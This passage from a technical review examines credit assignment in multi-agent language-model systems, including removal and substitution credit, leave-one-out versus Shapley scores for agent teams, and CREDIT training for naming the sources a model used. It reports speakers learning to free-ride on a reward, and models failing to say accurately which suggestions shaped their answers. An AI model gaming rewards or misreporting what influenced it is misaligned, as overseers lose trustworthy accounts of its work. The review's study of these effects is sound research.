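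Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove this for removal effects in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, provided that the result without an agent doesn't depend on what that agent wrote. (They are not the team behind LoRIF.) The same argument applies to joint and substitution credit, so before any rescaling, all three push a speaker in the same direction on average and differ only in the size and noise of the push.

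### Results on the first model

Chaudhuri and Ghosh trained Qwen3-VL-8B with several versions of each credit. The *sequence-level* versions use the GSPO optimiser, which limits how much each update changes the probability of a whole message, rather than the probability of each token.

| Training of the speakers | Correct answers | Words per message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 43.5 |
| Joint credit | 34.7% | 48.6 |
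| Joint credit, sequence-level (GSPO) | 32.2% | 50.1 |
| Removal credit | 35.2% | 108.0 |
| Removal credit, sequence-level | 34.0% | 52.4 |
| Substitution credit | 21.9% | 131.7 |
| Centralised model, for comparison | 38.7% | – |

On the 677 test questions, removal credit beat joint credit by only three answers. The choice of questions alone gives each percentage a standard error of about 1.8 points. The speakers trained with removal credit also wrote more than twice as much, because training had no penalty for exceeding the limit. Extra words can help even without training, since accuracy rose by 2.8 points when untrained speakers could write up to 128 words.

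The sequence-level versions give a fairer comparison because both stayed within the limit. Removal credit was 1.8 points ahead in that comparison, and 6.2 points ahead in a third pair of runs that left out the division by the standard deviation. This is some evidence for removal credit, but Chaudhuri and Ghosh don't report error bars or the number of training seeds, so each figure seems to come from a single training run.

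Substitution credit scored too low for the choice of questions to explain the difference. Chaudhuri and Ghosh conclude that comparing a speaker with its own alternative messages is harmful. But their substitution credit also drops the joint term, which their removal credit keeps, so the experiment changed two things at once. If all three credits push in the same average direction, it is also hard to see why substitution itself would make speakers worse than untrained ones. A problem with noise, step size or this particular run seems more likely.

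### A second model reverses the order

On Qwen, removal credit beat GSPO with joint credit by 3.0 points, but on InternVL3.5-8B, GSPO was ahead in three of four comparisons. The main results for the two models use different listeners, however. The Qwen listener reasons in writing before it answers, while the InternVL listener immediately picks the most probable option. The type of listener affects scores a lot. The Qwen speakers trained with joint credit scored 34.7% with the first kind and 30.7% with the second.

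Chaudhuri and Ghosh also tested the InternVL speakers with a listener that reasons before answering. On the Qwen-certified questions, GSPO still beat removal credit, by 35.3% to 31.5%, so the choice of listener can't explain the whole reversal. But the 6.8-point swing between the two models is only about twice its standard error, and that error doesn't account for differences between training runs.

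GSPO and removal credit also differ in both the optimiser and the credit. Ordinary joint credit is a better comparison for removal credit, because only the added term differs. These are the results on InternVL with the listener that answers immediately:

| Certifier of the training questions | Certifier of the test questions | Joint credit | Removal credit | GSPO with joint credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
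| Qwen | Qwen | 30.7% | 32.9% | 34.3% |
| Qwen | InternVL | 29.5% | 30.9% | 30.4% |
| InternVL | Qwen | 36.8% | 31.8% | 35.6% |
| InternVL | InternVL | 31.8% | 28.3% | 30.5% |

Even within one model, removal credit beats joint credit when the training questions are Qwen-certified and loses when they are InternVL-certified. Chaudhuri and Ghosh say that the choice of training questions mattered more than the choice of credit on this model, but each set of questions had its own training run, and with only one run per set, the effect of the questions can't be distinguished from chance.

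Li and colleagues also had mixed results with a pair of agents, one that thinks about a mathematics problem and one that solves it. With one optimiser, all four models scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher on the MATH500 benchmark when trained with removal credit than with a shared reward. With another optimiser, GSPO, removal credit gave a score 1.4 points higher than the shared reward for Qwen2.5-1.5B but 2.6 points lower for OLMo3-7B.

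### Who certified the questions

The advantage of seeing all the views also depends on the certifier. Chaudhuri and Ghosh certified the questions twice, once with Qwen3-VL-32B and once with InternVL3.5-38B. The table shows the centralised model's lead over the untrained speakers and listener, in percentage points.

| Model | Listener | Qwen-certified questions | InternVL-certified questions |
|---|---|---|---|
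| Qwen3-VL-8B | Reasons first | 10.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Answers immediately | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Reasons first | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Answers immediately | 5.8 | 2.4 |

The two certifiers sorted the questions into three groups: answerable with no image, answerable from one view, and neither. Each group was almost the same size for both certifiers, but they agreed on only 60.9% of individual questions. Random labels in the same proportions would agree on about 37%.

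Chaudhuri and Ghosh suggest that a certifier selects questions that are especially hard for models like itself. This fits the Qwen results but not the InternVL ones, because the gap there is no larger on InternVL-certified questions. With the listener that answers immediately, all five models they tested had a larger gap on the Qwen-certified set. Perhaps those questions depend more on seeing the images together.

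The choice of certifier affects how impressive the training looks. Removal credit closed 65% of the 10.0-point gap on one certifier's questions, but the gap on the other certifier's questions was only 2.2 points.

### Free-riding on what the listener can guess

About 30% of the questions needed no image, because the listener could answer them from the wording or from background knowledge. When Chaudhuri and Ghosh added these to the training set, the speakers trained with removal credit almost stopped describing their views. Their messages shrank from 108 words to 29, and accuracy on the questions that needed images fell from 35.2% to 27.2%, slightly below that of untrained speakers. Accuracy on the questions that needed no image rose to 55.1%, the highest of any trained version.

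Chaudhuri and Ghosh call this *free-riding*, meaning that the speakers get rewarded for answers the listener would have given anyway. Free-riding can't be the full explanation, because if messages made no difference to these questions, every set would earn the same reward and training would change nothing. Short messages must have earned slightly more, perhaps because descriptions of the scene distracted the listener from a good guess. Consistent with this, accuracy on these questions rose from 52.7% to 58.9% when untrained speakers could decline to report anything.

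Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small advantage in reward into a large training update. If four sets of messages earn rewards between 0.90 and 0.92, the division gives them scores as far apart as if the rewards had ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. The leave-one-out term didn't prevent free-riding here, probably because removal credit still includes the joint score.

Agents can also stop contributing for other reasons. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a team in which one agent plans and another reasons. They masked each agent's messages and measured how much the next message changed. After training with a shared reward, the reasoning agent had much less influence and often just repeated or summarised the plan. Zhang and colleagues trace this partly to a formula that divides the credit by the number of turns, which favours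 short conversations. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, and their own training method raised it to 78.4%.

### Where substitution worked

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed substitution credit in *Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in LLM Collaboration*, the March version of a paper later renamed *The Trace Is the State*. Their method, C3, credits a message with its result minus the average result of alternative messages from the same agent. This assumes that the team can resume from exactly the same state for each alternative, which rounding can prevent.

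The C3 experiments used two agents trained on mathematics, a Reasoner that writes a plan and an Actor that reads it and answers. With Qwen3-4B and five training seeds, C3 reached 82.8% on MATH500, against 74.5% for a form of joint credit and 62.9% for the starting model. The 8.3-point lead over joint credit had a 95% interval of 7.5 to 9.1 points, so the choice of seed doesn't explain it. On two easier benchmarks, where the starting model already scored above 90%, the lead was at most 0.3 points. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, C3 was 1.1 points behind joint credit on MATH500, which is about one standard deviation between seeds.

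These tests limited each message to 512 tokens. When the limit was 2,048, the starting model alone scored 88.5%, C3 reached 89.5%, and joint credit reached 89.0% before its training run collapsed. Much of the 8.3-point lead may therefore come from learning to finish within a tight limit. The tests with longer messages also used different decoding and only one trained model per method, so the comparison isn't exact.

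C3 and the multi-view study still disagree sharply about substitution, and they differ in many ways that could explain it.

| | C3 | Multi-view study |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that learn | Reasoner and Actor | Speakers only |
| Order of messages | The Actor reads the Reasoner's plan | All speakers write at once |
| Reward | Whether the final answer is right | Probability of the correct option |
| Reader of the messages in testing | The trained Actor | A listener that reasons first, unlike the one used in training |
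| Length limit | Enforced | Requested but not enforced |
| Training seeds | Five | Not reported |

The change of listener deserves the most attention. The speakers trained with substitution credit learned to write for a listener that answers immediately, but Chaudhuri and Ghosh do not report these speakers' scores with that listener. On InternVL, the benefit of removal credit on Qwen-certified questions disappeared when the listener changed in this way.

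Scaling may also have contributed to the long messages. The formula for substitution credit doesn't divide by the standard deviation, although this run's listed settings include that division. The two other versions without it also produced messages of more than 130 words, so substitution may not have caused the length at all. Separating these explanations would require training with removal and substitution effects in otherwise identical formulas, over several seeds.

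### What a training gain says about an explanation

Explaining an answer requires comparing credit across speakers, but training depends only on how credit differs among the messages that the same speaker might have sent. Suppose the true effects are 0.5 for Speaker 1's message and 0.1 for Speaker 2's. Adding 1 to the credit of every message Speaker 2 might send would leave the expected training update unchanged, but it would make Speaker 2 look like the main source of the answer. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) notes that such shifts can change the order of the scores without changing the expected update, so useful training doesn't require an accurate ranking.

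Chen and colleagues measured how large a shift using silence can cause. At 150 points in a three-agent team, they compared the average result over the Reasoner's alternative messages with the result when its message was missing. Across 52 points where the choice of message strongly affected the final answer and the alternatives differed in value, the average difference was only 0.02, but the middle half of the differences ranged from −0.08 to +0.19, partly because of noise. Results with an empty message and a fixed placeholder were not detectably different, so in this team it didn't seem to matter whether the Reasoner was absent or present but silent. Nobody has made the same check for the observers in the multi-view task.

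In practice, too, success in training does not always track the accuracy of credit. The March version of C3 compared how the credits ranked alternative messages with separate estimates of the messages' value. When Chen and colleagues stopped replaying from a fixed point, the team's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 86.5%, but the rank correlation between credits and estimates barely changed, from 0.273 to 0.258. Both correlations are low, so C3 trained a good team even though its credits ranked individual messages poorly.

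Training a model on rewards that carry no information can still improve it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a case in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The same random rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo2 models, or made them worse.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained two checkpoints of one OLMo-2 model on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. Over 16 runs, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. The best run of the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, so a researcher who saw only that run would have seen a large gain from rewards that carried no information. The size of a gain therefore reflects the starting model and the particular run as much as the quality of the credit.

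A fair test of credit scores compares them with the same procedure run without them. Zhang did this with an agent that had failed 30 household tasks in a text game, using credit scores to pick the step to change and repeated trials to pick the new action. The agent then succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than when it repeated its original action at that step. But it succeeded only 3.3 points more often than when a randomly chosen step was changed, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. Much of the benefit may have come from trying several actions, regardless of which step was changed.

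In the multi-view study, the difference in R directly measures the effect of silencing a speaker, because the listener that supplies the rewards reads fixed messages and gives a probability for a known correct option. The leave-one-out effects therefore don't need a training gain to confirm them. But even a correctly measured effect can mislead about which speakers helped.

In one episode, five speakers see a town from the air, and the listener is asked how many tennis courts there are. Two speakers see none, one reports a blue court, one reports a red court, and the last reports two green courts. The three reports describe the same two courts, but the listener adds them and answers four. If it kept adding this way, removing the last speaker's message would lower the total to two, which is correct, so the mistake would be blamed on the only speaker who reported both courts.

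## Finding the agent a team cannot do without

Removing one agent at a time works best when an agent does a job that no other agent on the team can do. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for using the method on teams. It explains a team's success rate over many tasks, whereas most earlier examples concerned one listener's answer to one question. Each source it removes is a whole agent, along with everything that agent would have written.

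### Three choices behind every score

Lu and colleagues treat the team as a cooperative game. Let v(S) be the team's average result when only the agents in group S work as usual. The score of agent i is then

score of agent i = Σ w(S) × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. The experimenter has to choose the weights w, what happens to the agents outside S, and what v measures.

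Leave-one-out measures an agent's effect only on the group that contains everyone else, while the Shapley value takes a weighted average of its effects on groups of every size. The *Banzhaf value* gives every group equal weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ for a team of n, so it is the agent's average effect when each of the others has a 50% chance of being present. ContextCite's regression estimates the same average if it has no penalty. Unlike Shapley values, Banzhaf values need not add up to the team's total.

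Lu and colleagues compared three ways of handling the agents outside S: deleting them, using a language-model judge to simulate their absence, and *model replacement*, which keeps each agent's role but gives it to another model.

The choice of v can reverse a ranking. In a medical team, keeping the original model in the specialist role raised diagnostic accuracy by 1.6 percentage points but lowered the score on ethics questions by 6 points. The diagnostic gain is fewer than two of the 100 questions, so only the drop in the ethics score gives much reason to act.

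### How well single removals match Shapley values

The first version of the paper, from May 2026, tested teams of four or five workers on 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks. The teams ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash for crafting in a Minecraft-like game (PlanCraft), Claude 3.5 Haiku for office work (WorkBench) and GPT-5 mini for research questions (BrowseComp-Plus). A revised version added programming tasks (LiveCodeBench) and used GPT-5.4.

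Each team worked in four ways. In *independent* teams, the workers attempt the task separately and the team gives the most common answer. In *decentralised* teams, the workers also read one another's findings. *Centralised* teams add an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the work, decides when to stop and writes the final answer. *Hybrid* teams have an orchestrator and also let the workers communicate with one another.

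With GPT-5.4 and deletion, the rankings from leave-one-out and from exact Shapley values had an average correlation of 0.82. With other models, the average was 0.75, so the agreement doesn't depend on GPT-5.4. On LiveCodeBench, the correlation was at least 0.95 for every type of team. On WorkBench, it was 0.90 in the centralised team, 0.50 in the independent team and 0.10 in the decentralised team. Two random rankings of five agents have an average correlation of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the last two results could easily be due to chance.

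Lu and colleagues suggest that the workers on WorkBench were hard to tell apart because the full team had reached its limit. Two of the agents also had identical tools, for customer records and email. If either could do the other's work, leave-one-out would undervalue both. An orchestrator could give them different jobs, which might explain the better agreement in the centralised team.

Lu and colleagues also removed agents in each ranking's order and averaged the team's success over the removals. With GPT-5.4, the leave-one-out order did only 0.004 worse than the Shapley order, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because every order starts with the full team and ends with no agents, and because the order hardly matters where the agents are hard to tell apart.

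The savings from leave-one-out are clearer. It needs n + 1 conditions, while exact Shapley values need 2ⁿ − 1. When agents were deleted, leave-one-out reduced token use by a factor of 2.2 to 3.3, and on BrowseComp-Plus the cost fell from $4,165 to $1,857. The reduction is smaller than the number of conditions would suggest because the conditions it skips have smaller teams, which write less. When an agent's model is replaced instead, every role stays filled, and the reduction reached a factor of 11.9 on WorkBench.

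### Asking a judge instead of removing the agent

A judge can read the transcript and predict whether the team would have succeeded without certain agents. This takes much less computation than running the reduced teams, but the predictions were poor. The table shows how well GPT-5 mini's predictions ranked the reduced teams in the first version, compared with running them.

| Benchmark | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
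|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| WorkBench | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.02 | −0.22 | 0.34 | −0.02 |

The predicted success rates were inaccurate even where their order was roughly right. In PlanCraft's centralised team, the rank correlation was 0.81, but the predictions were much less accurate than guessing the average for every reduced team. Two other judges did no better overall.

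On WorkBench, the judges' predictions also divided the credit almost evenly among the agents, although deleting agents showed that the orchestrator mattered far more than any other agent. A transcript of a successful run doesn't show what happens when the orchestrator is missing.

### Why the method works for a veto player

A *veto player* is an agent without whom the team achieves nothing, whoever else is present. In symbols, v(S) = 0 for every group S that lacks this agent. The orchestrator on WorkBench seems to have been one. In the first version of the experiments, the centralised team succeeded on 39% of tasks and the orchestrator's leave-one-out score was about 0.39, so the team's success rate fell to about zero without it. In the hybrid team, both figures were 36%.

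Leave-one-out works here because no other agent can supply what is missing. The veto player's effect is the team's whole success rate, and no other agent's can be larger. Shapley and Banzhaf values also put the veto player first. For any other agent j, the veto player's lead over j is a weighted average of

v(S with the veto player) − v(S with j)

over groups S that contain neither. The second term is always zero, and a success rate can't be negative, so the lead can't be negative either. Agreement about the top agent is therefore guaranteed in such a team, and it is no evidence that the methods would agree in a team without a veto player.

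It also raises the correlation between the rankings. Two rankings of six agents that share the top agent and order the other five at random have an average correlation of 0.43. The correlation in WorkBench's centralised team is 0.90, well above that, so leave-one-out probably ordered the workers reasonably well too.

The workshop version of the research, *Agent That Matters*, found a veto player in MetaGPT, a team of agents organised like a software company. On two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, the team depended on its Product Manager, while the QA Engineer, who tests the code, added little or made the results worse. This is probably because the Product Manager writes the requirements that everyone else builds on, while the QA Engineer starts after the code has been written. Leave-one-out was a reliable substitute for Shapley and Banzhaf values in this kind of hierarchy.

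However, a veto player may do its job badly. Lu and colleagues later gave MetaGPT's roles to a different model, Qwen3 Coder 30B, one at a time. The team's solve rate on MBPP was 22 percentage points higher with Qwen as Product Manager than with the original GPT-4o mini. The WorkBench orchestrator's score was 0.39 when its role was left empty, but about 0.06 when another model filled it. Deletion showed only that these teams needed some model in the role.

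The scores of the other agents are less certain. On PlanCraft, some workers in the orchestrated teams scored as low as 0.02, or one task in 50. On WorkBench, deleting the lowest-ranked agent raised the centralised team's success from 39% to 55%. But that agent was chosen because it scored about −0.16, which is the same 16-point gain, so the gain may be exaggerated for the same reason as the first estimates of helpful wrong messages. In the revised experiments, deleting one agent raised success by at most 8 points with GPT-5.4, but by about 15 points in the centralised and hybrid WorkBench teams with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

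### Adding a second manager

The result no longer holds if the team includes a duplicate of that agent. Suppose a manager assigns tasks to two workers, each of whom can do a different half of them. Without a manager, no task gets done. If the team adds a second manager who can do everything the first one does, removing either manager alone doesn't stop any task from getting done.

| Agent | Leave-one-out, one manager | Shapley and Banzhaf, one manager | Leave-one-out, two managers | Shapley, two managers | Banzhaf, two managers |
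|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Second manager | – | – | 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Each worker | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.375 |

The first manager does the same work in both teams, but its leave-one-out score falls from the highest possible value to zero, as with cloned agents. An experimenter who trusted the zeros might remove both managers, and the team would then achieve nothing. Each manager's Shapley and Banzhaf values are still above zero, but they are now lower than the workers'.

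A worker that can take over the planning when the manager is missing has the same effect as an exact copy of the manager, and the experimenter may not know that the worker can do this.

### From 100 agents to 1.67 million

Larger teams are more likely to contain such substitutes, so a result from five agents may not hold for 50. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in simulations of social networks, where researchers often use a small group of agents to find out who drives a trend.

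Their data came from real people, 1,671,587 active users of the social network Bluesky over 14 days in April 2026. For each user, they recorded followers, posts on a topic and replies to those posts, all on a logarithmic scale. They combined the averages of these three features into one measure of how much attention the topic got:

attention = log(1 + average reach × average activity × average replies)

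They divided this total among users using the Aumann–Shapley value, a relative of the Shapley value that increases everyone's features from zero together and adds up each user's effect along the way. For this measure, a user's share is the average of their fractions of the group's total reach, total activity and total replies. The calculation takes milliseconds for a million users and doesn't require removing any of them.

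Tang and colleagues compared the full population with panels of 100 users drawn from the most visible 5%, which they consider typical of small studies. For a technology topic, the top 10% of users by followers received 24% of the credit in the full population and 48% in the panels. The share of the top 1% depends strongly on what one measures:

| Outcome to explain | All 1.67 million users | 100 visible users | 100 random users |
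|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the topic | 3.7% | 11.3% | 0.8% |
| Variance between users | 9.7% | 78.3% | 7.4% |
| Inequality between users (Gini) | 5.7% | 63.5% | 4.5% |

In the small study, prominent accounts appeared to drive the differences between users, but in the full population the other 99% received most of the credit. Tang and colleagues therefore ask that anyone who claims a certain kind of agent drives a phenomenon either analyze it at realistic scale or show that the result holds across scales.

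Most of the shift comes from choosing visible users, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, rather than from the small number of users. In random panels of 100 (last column), the top 1% got slightly too little credit instead of far too much. The visible users also kept almost the same order among themselves. An analysis of a small panel can therefore rank the panel's members correctly and still be badly wrong about which kind of user matters.

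Changing the group can alter the relative credit of two agents who stay in it. In an example from Tang and colleagues, three agents have strengths 1, 1 and 2, and the outcome depends on the products of each pair. The strongest agent gets 40% of the credit and the others get 30% each. If one of the weaker agents is removed, the remaining two get 50% each, because the only product left involves both of them. Tang and colleagues also proved that a single correction factor always converts small-group shares into full-group shares when agents' contributions add up, but can fail when they interact.

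They also tested leave-one-out on artificial data. It was exact when the agents' contributions were additive. When agents interacted in pairs, its average error was 0.17, compared with 0.012 for sampled Shapley values, but it still ranked the top five agents almost correctly. The interactions were random, so the test doesn't show how well leave-one-out handles duplicate agents.

None of this directly measures how removal effects change as a team of language models grows. Tang and colleagues list leave-one-out as tested on about 1,000 agents, citing Lu and colleagues, but the teams in *Agents that Matter* had four to six agents.

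### Checking a team by removing pairs

Before relying on leave-one-out, an experimenter needs to know whether another agent could do the removed agent's job. The agents' job descriptions are a good place to start. On WorkBench, they show that two agents have identical tools. Adding a condition that removes both agents would test whether they replace each other.

Job descriptions don't show every case where one agent can substitute for another, so it is safer to test removing each pair of agents. This takes n(n − 1)/2 more conditions than removing agents one at a time. With six agents, the total is 22 conditions, compared with 63 for exact Shapley values. With ten, it is 56, compared with 1,023. In the example with two managers, removing either one changes nothing and removing both reduces success to zero, so the pair has an interaction of −1.

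Such a large effect takes few runs to detect. If removing a pair lowers success from 40% to zero, about 12 runs in each condition are enough, by the formula used earlier for single messages. Smaller interactions take more runs, because estimating each one combines four measured success rates instead of two.

Removing pairs fails when three agents can do the same job, since one of them always remains. After the single removals, removing all the agents with effects near zero at once also covers that case, and it adds only one condition, whatever the size of the team. If success stays the same, the rest of the team doesn't need any of them. If it falls, either some of them could replace one another or several small effects have added up, and removing smaller groups can show which.

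If removing an agent stops the whole team, it helps to also run the team with another model in that role. If the team then does just as well, it needs someone in the role, but not that particular model.

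## Removal tests as labels for training models to name their sources

Rerunning a listener with each source removed in turn takes extra computation for every answer, and a user who sees only the answer can't do it. *Did the Model Use That?* introduces CREDIT, which instead trains models to name the sources they used. CREDIT runs removal tests in advance and uses the results as training labels. These labels define which explanation counts as correct, so the model also learns any errors in them.

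### How CREDIT labels a source

Each source in the experiments points to a known answer, as when a user writes that they think the answer is X. The prompt tells the listener to end its response by naming any information its answer depends on, or "none" if it answered "from your own knowledge alone". The researchers take one answer with the source present, then sample four without it and count how many of those four match the source's answer.

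| Answer with the source present | Matches among the four answers without it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The source's answer | 0 or 1 | Influential |
| The source's answer | 2 | Unscored |
| The source's answer | 3 or 4 | Non-influential |
| Any other answer | Any number | Non-influential |

The researchers discard the unscored cases. In the others, they keep the model's own reasoning and answer and rewrite only the last line. If the source was influential, the new line names it and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise, the line reads "none". They then fine-tune the model on these edited responses.

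The last row of the table excludes a kind of influence found earlier. In the rolling problem, a message proposing 1.73 mm seems to have helped the listener reach 7.00 mm. CREDIT would label that message non-influential whatever the result of removing it, because the listener didn't adopt its answer.

### Noise in the labels

When the listener gives the source's answer, the label depends on chance and on how often the listener would give that answer without the source.

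| Chance of the same answer without the source | Influential | Non-influential | Unscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 95% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 25% | 74% | 5% | 21% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| 75% | 5% | 74% | 21% |

At 50%, a scored label is no better than a coin toss. Using only one answer with the source present adds more noise. If a source has no effect and the listener gives the source's answer a third of the time with or without it, the label will still be "influential" in about 20% of cases.

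Such cases seem to be rare in the trivia questions the researchers used, probably because a model usually either knows the answer or doesn't. As a check, they sampled eight answers with a user's suggestion and eight without it. On average, the suggestion made its answer 82 to 86 percentage points more common when the label was "influential", and 7 to 9 points more common when it was "non-influential". When the researchers simulated redrawing the four answers given without the source, 97% to 98% of labels stayed the same. They didn't redraw the answer given with the source, so the simulation left out part of the noise.

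Leaving out the unscored cases, where two of the four removal answers match the original, makes the test easier because models make more mistakes when the removal answers are split. Among non-influential sources that suggested the answer it gave, the trained Qwen3-8B wrongly named 16% when all four removal answers matched, but 40% when only three did. It also missed 46% of influential sources when one removal answer matched, compared with 29% when none did. The unscored cases make up only 1% to 6% of all cases with user suggestions, so they can't change the overall scores much. But they all come from answers that agree with the suggestion, and for one model they were about a tenth of those answers. When the researchers also dropped cases with one or three matches, the trained models' scores rose by 0.02 to 0.04.

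Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use stricter labels in *Would this change your answer?* They edit a prompt, sample 30 responses to each version, and count the edit as having an effect if it changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points. They count it as having no effect if the change is at most 15 points, and drop edits that fall in between. With 30 responses per version, an edit that does nothing will almost never appear to cause a 50-point change, but the test set leaves out most moderate effects.

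Training can work despite some random noise in the labels. CREDIT scored 0.83 with one removal answer per question and 0.86 with four, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change without a hint, and deliberately made some of the labels wrong. Training worked when at least 70% of the labels were right and failed at 60% or below, but they tested this on only one model and one task.

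### Results on user suggestions

The researchers measured *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of influential sources that the model names and the share of non-influential sources that it doesn't name. A model scores 0.50 if it always names the source, never names it, or guesses at random.

Eleven frontier models, which the researchers prompted but didn't train, scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions. Nine of them named only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini named 71% of influential suggestions, but also 65% of non-influential ones. These models may have used a different meaning of "depends on" than the removal test does. Spelling out the test's criterion in the prompt helped the open models little or not at all, but the researchers didn't try this on the frontier models.

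CREDIT improved all four open models the researchers trained. The main test uses 105 trivia questions, each asked once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one.

| Model | Before training | After training | After training, 1,708 questions | After training, only answers that agree with the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
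| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Training Qwen3-8B from the same base model with two more seeds gave scores of 0.87 and 0.90. Scores varied across seeds by far less than the gain of 0.37, so a lucky seed does not explain the gain for this model. The other three models were trained with one seed each. When the researchers shuffled the labels among the examples, Qwen3-8B scored 0.50, so the improvement came from the labels and not from practice at writing the last line.

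However, a simple rule that names the suggestion as a source whenever the answer agrees with it does nearly as well without any training. It scores 0.76 to 0.89 for the three Qwen-based models, because a model rarely gives a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced it. On the 1,708 questions, the rule beat CREDIT on both DeepSeek models, by 0.87 to 0.80 and 0.82 to 0.79. The last column of the table is more informative because it includes only answers that agree with the suggestion, where the rule always scores 0.50. CREDIT scores 0.74 to 0.82 on these answers, so the trained models can often identify whether such an answer depended on the suggestion.

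### Sources left out of the training

CREDIT trains on user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. The researchers also tested kinds of source absent from training, and a version of Qwen3-8B trained only on user suggestions.

| Source | Untrained | Trained on suggestions only | Trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggestion | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
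| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Question metadata (not in training) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| User claiming expertise (not in training) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the system prompt (not in training) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Training on suggestions alone made the model worse at naming tool outputs, because it learned to name only the user's suggestion or nothing. It wrote "none" in 63 of the 75 cases where a tool output influenced its answer. A researcher who tested this model only on suggestions would see its score rise from 0.49 to 0.82 and miss the decline on tool outputs.

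Even with all four kinds of source, the model didn't clearly improve on system-prompt notes, and its gains on the other new kinds depended on the wording. When the researchers rephrased the sources, the gain on metadata fell from 0.24 to 0.04 and the gain on claimed expertise from 0.11 to 0.08. Results were better on science questions with longer passages arguing for a wrong answer, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 across the three seeds.

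More varied training may transfer further. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the measured effects of edits to a wide range of prompts, mostly real user conversations. The models also became much better at predicting whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, although the training included no such hints. That task is easier than CREDIT's in one respect, because the model is told which part of the prompt to consider.

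### Why each model needs its own labels

Whether a source is influential depends on what the model would have answered without it. On the same 1,708 questions, each with two suggestions, the researchers found 126 cases where a suggestion was influential for Claude Opus 5.5, 897 for untrained Qwen3-8B and 1,413 for the untrained Qwen-based DeepSeek model. Training Claude on DeepSeek's labels would therefore often teach it to credit a suggestion that hadn't changed its answer.

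*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) builds separate datasets for each model for the same reason. Guo and colleagues compared two models of similar size, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that their correct explanations agreed on only 53% of examples, though a match required the same predicted answer as well as the same verdict on the hint. Training Qwen on Llama's labels instead of its own reduced its accuracy about its own behaviour from 88% to 69%.

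A model's labels can also become outdated as training changes its behaviour. Before CREDIT training, a wrong suggestion caused the Qwen-based DeepSeek model to change 51% of its correct answers to wrong ones. After training, the figure was 40%. The researchers therefore reran the removal tests on each trained model before scoring it. The training labels still describe the untrained model, but this may matter less than expected. Guo and colleagues trained a model on old labels while keeping its behaviour close to the original. Its explanations matched its new behaviour better than the old behaviour the labels described.

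### Two sources that agree

CREDIT's definition gives the wrong result for the delivery example if the listener can learn the day only from A and B. Without A's message, all four new answers are still "Thursday" because B's message remains, so A is non-influential, and likewise B. Under the definition, the correct last line is then "none", which the prompt defines as answering from the listener's own knowledge alone, even though the listener had no such knowledge.

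More samples, stricter thresholds or new seeds would all give the same wrong label, because the removal answers match four times out of four. These errors all push the model towards writing "none", unlike the random errors that Guo and colleagues introduced.

If the messages are less persuasive, the labels can also be inconsistent. Suppose the listener answers "Thursday" half the time when it has only one of the two messages. If it answered "Thursday" with both, there is about a 20% chance that one message is labelled influential and the other non-influential, even if the two are identical.

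*Did the Model Use That?* doesn't test agreeing sources. Its prompts with two or three sources contain only conflicting answers, so removing one source never leaves another that supports the same answer. On 500 questions with two conflicting sources, CREDIT raised the balanced accuracy of the three Qwen-based models from 0.61–0.67 to 0.75–0.79. Since CREDIT normally trains on one source at a time, the trained model has never seen an example with the wrong "none" described above. When A and B agree, it might well name both, and the definition would then count two errors.

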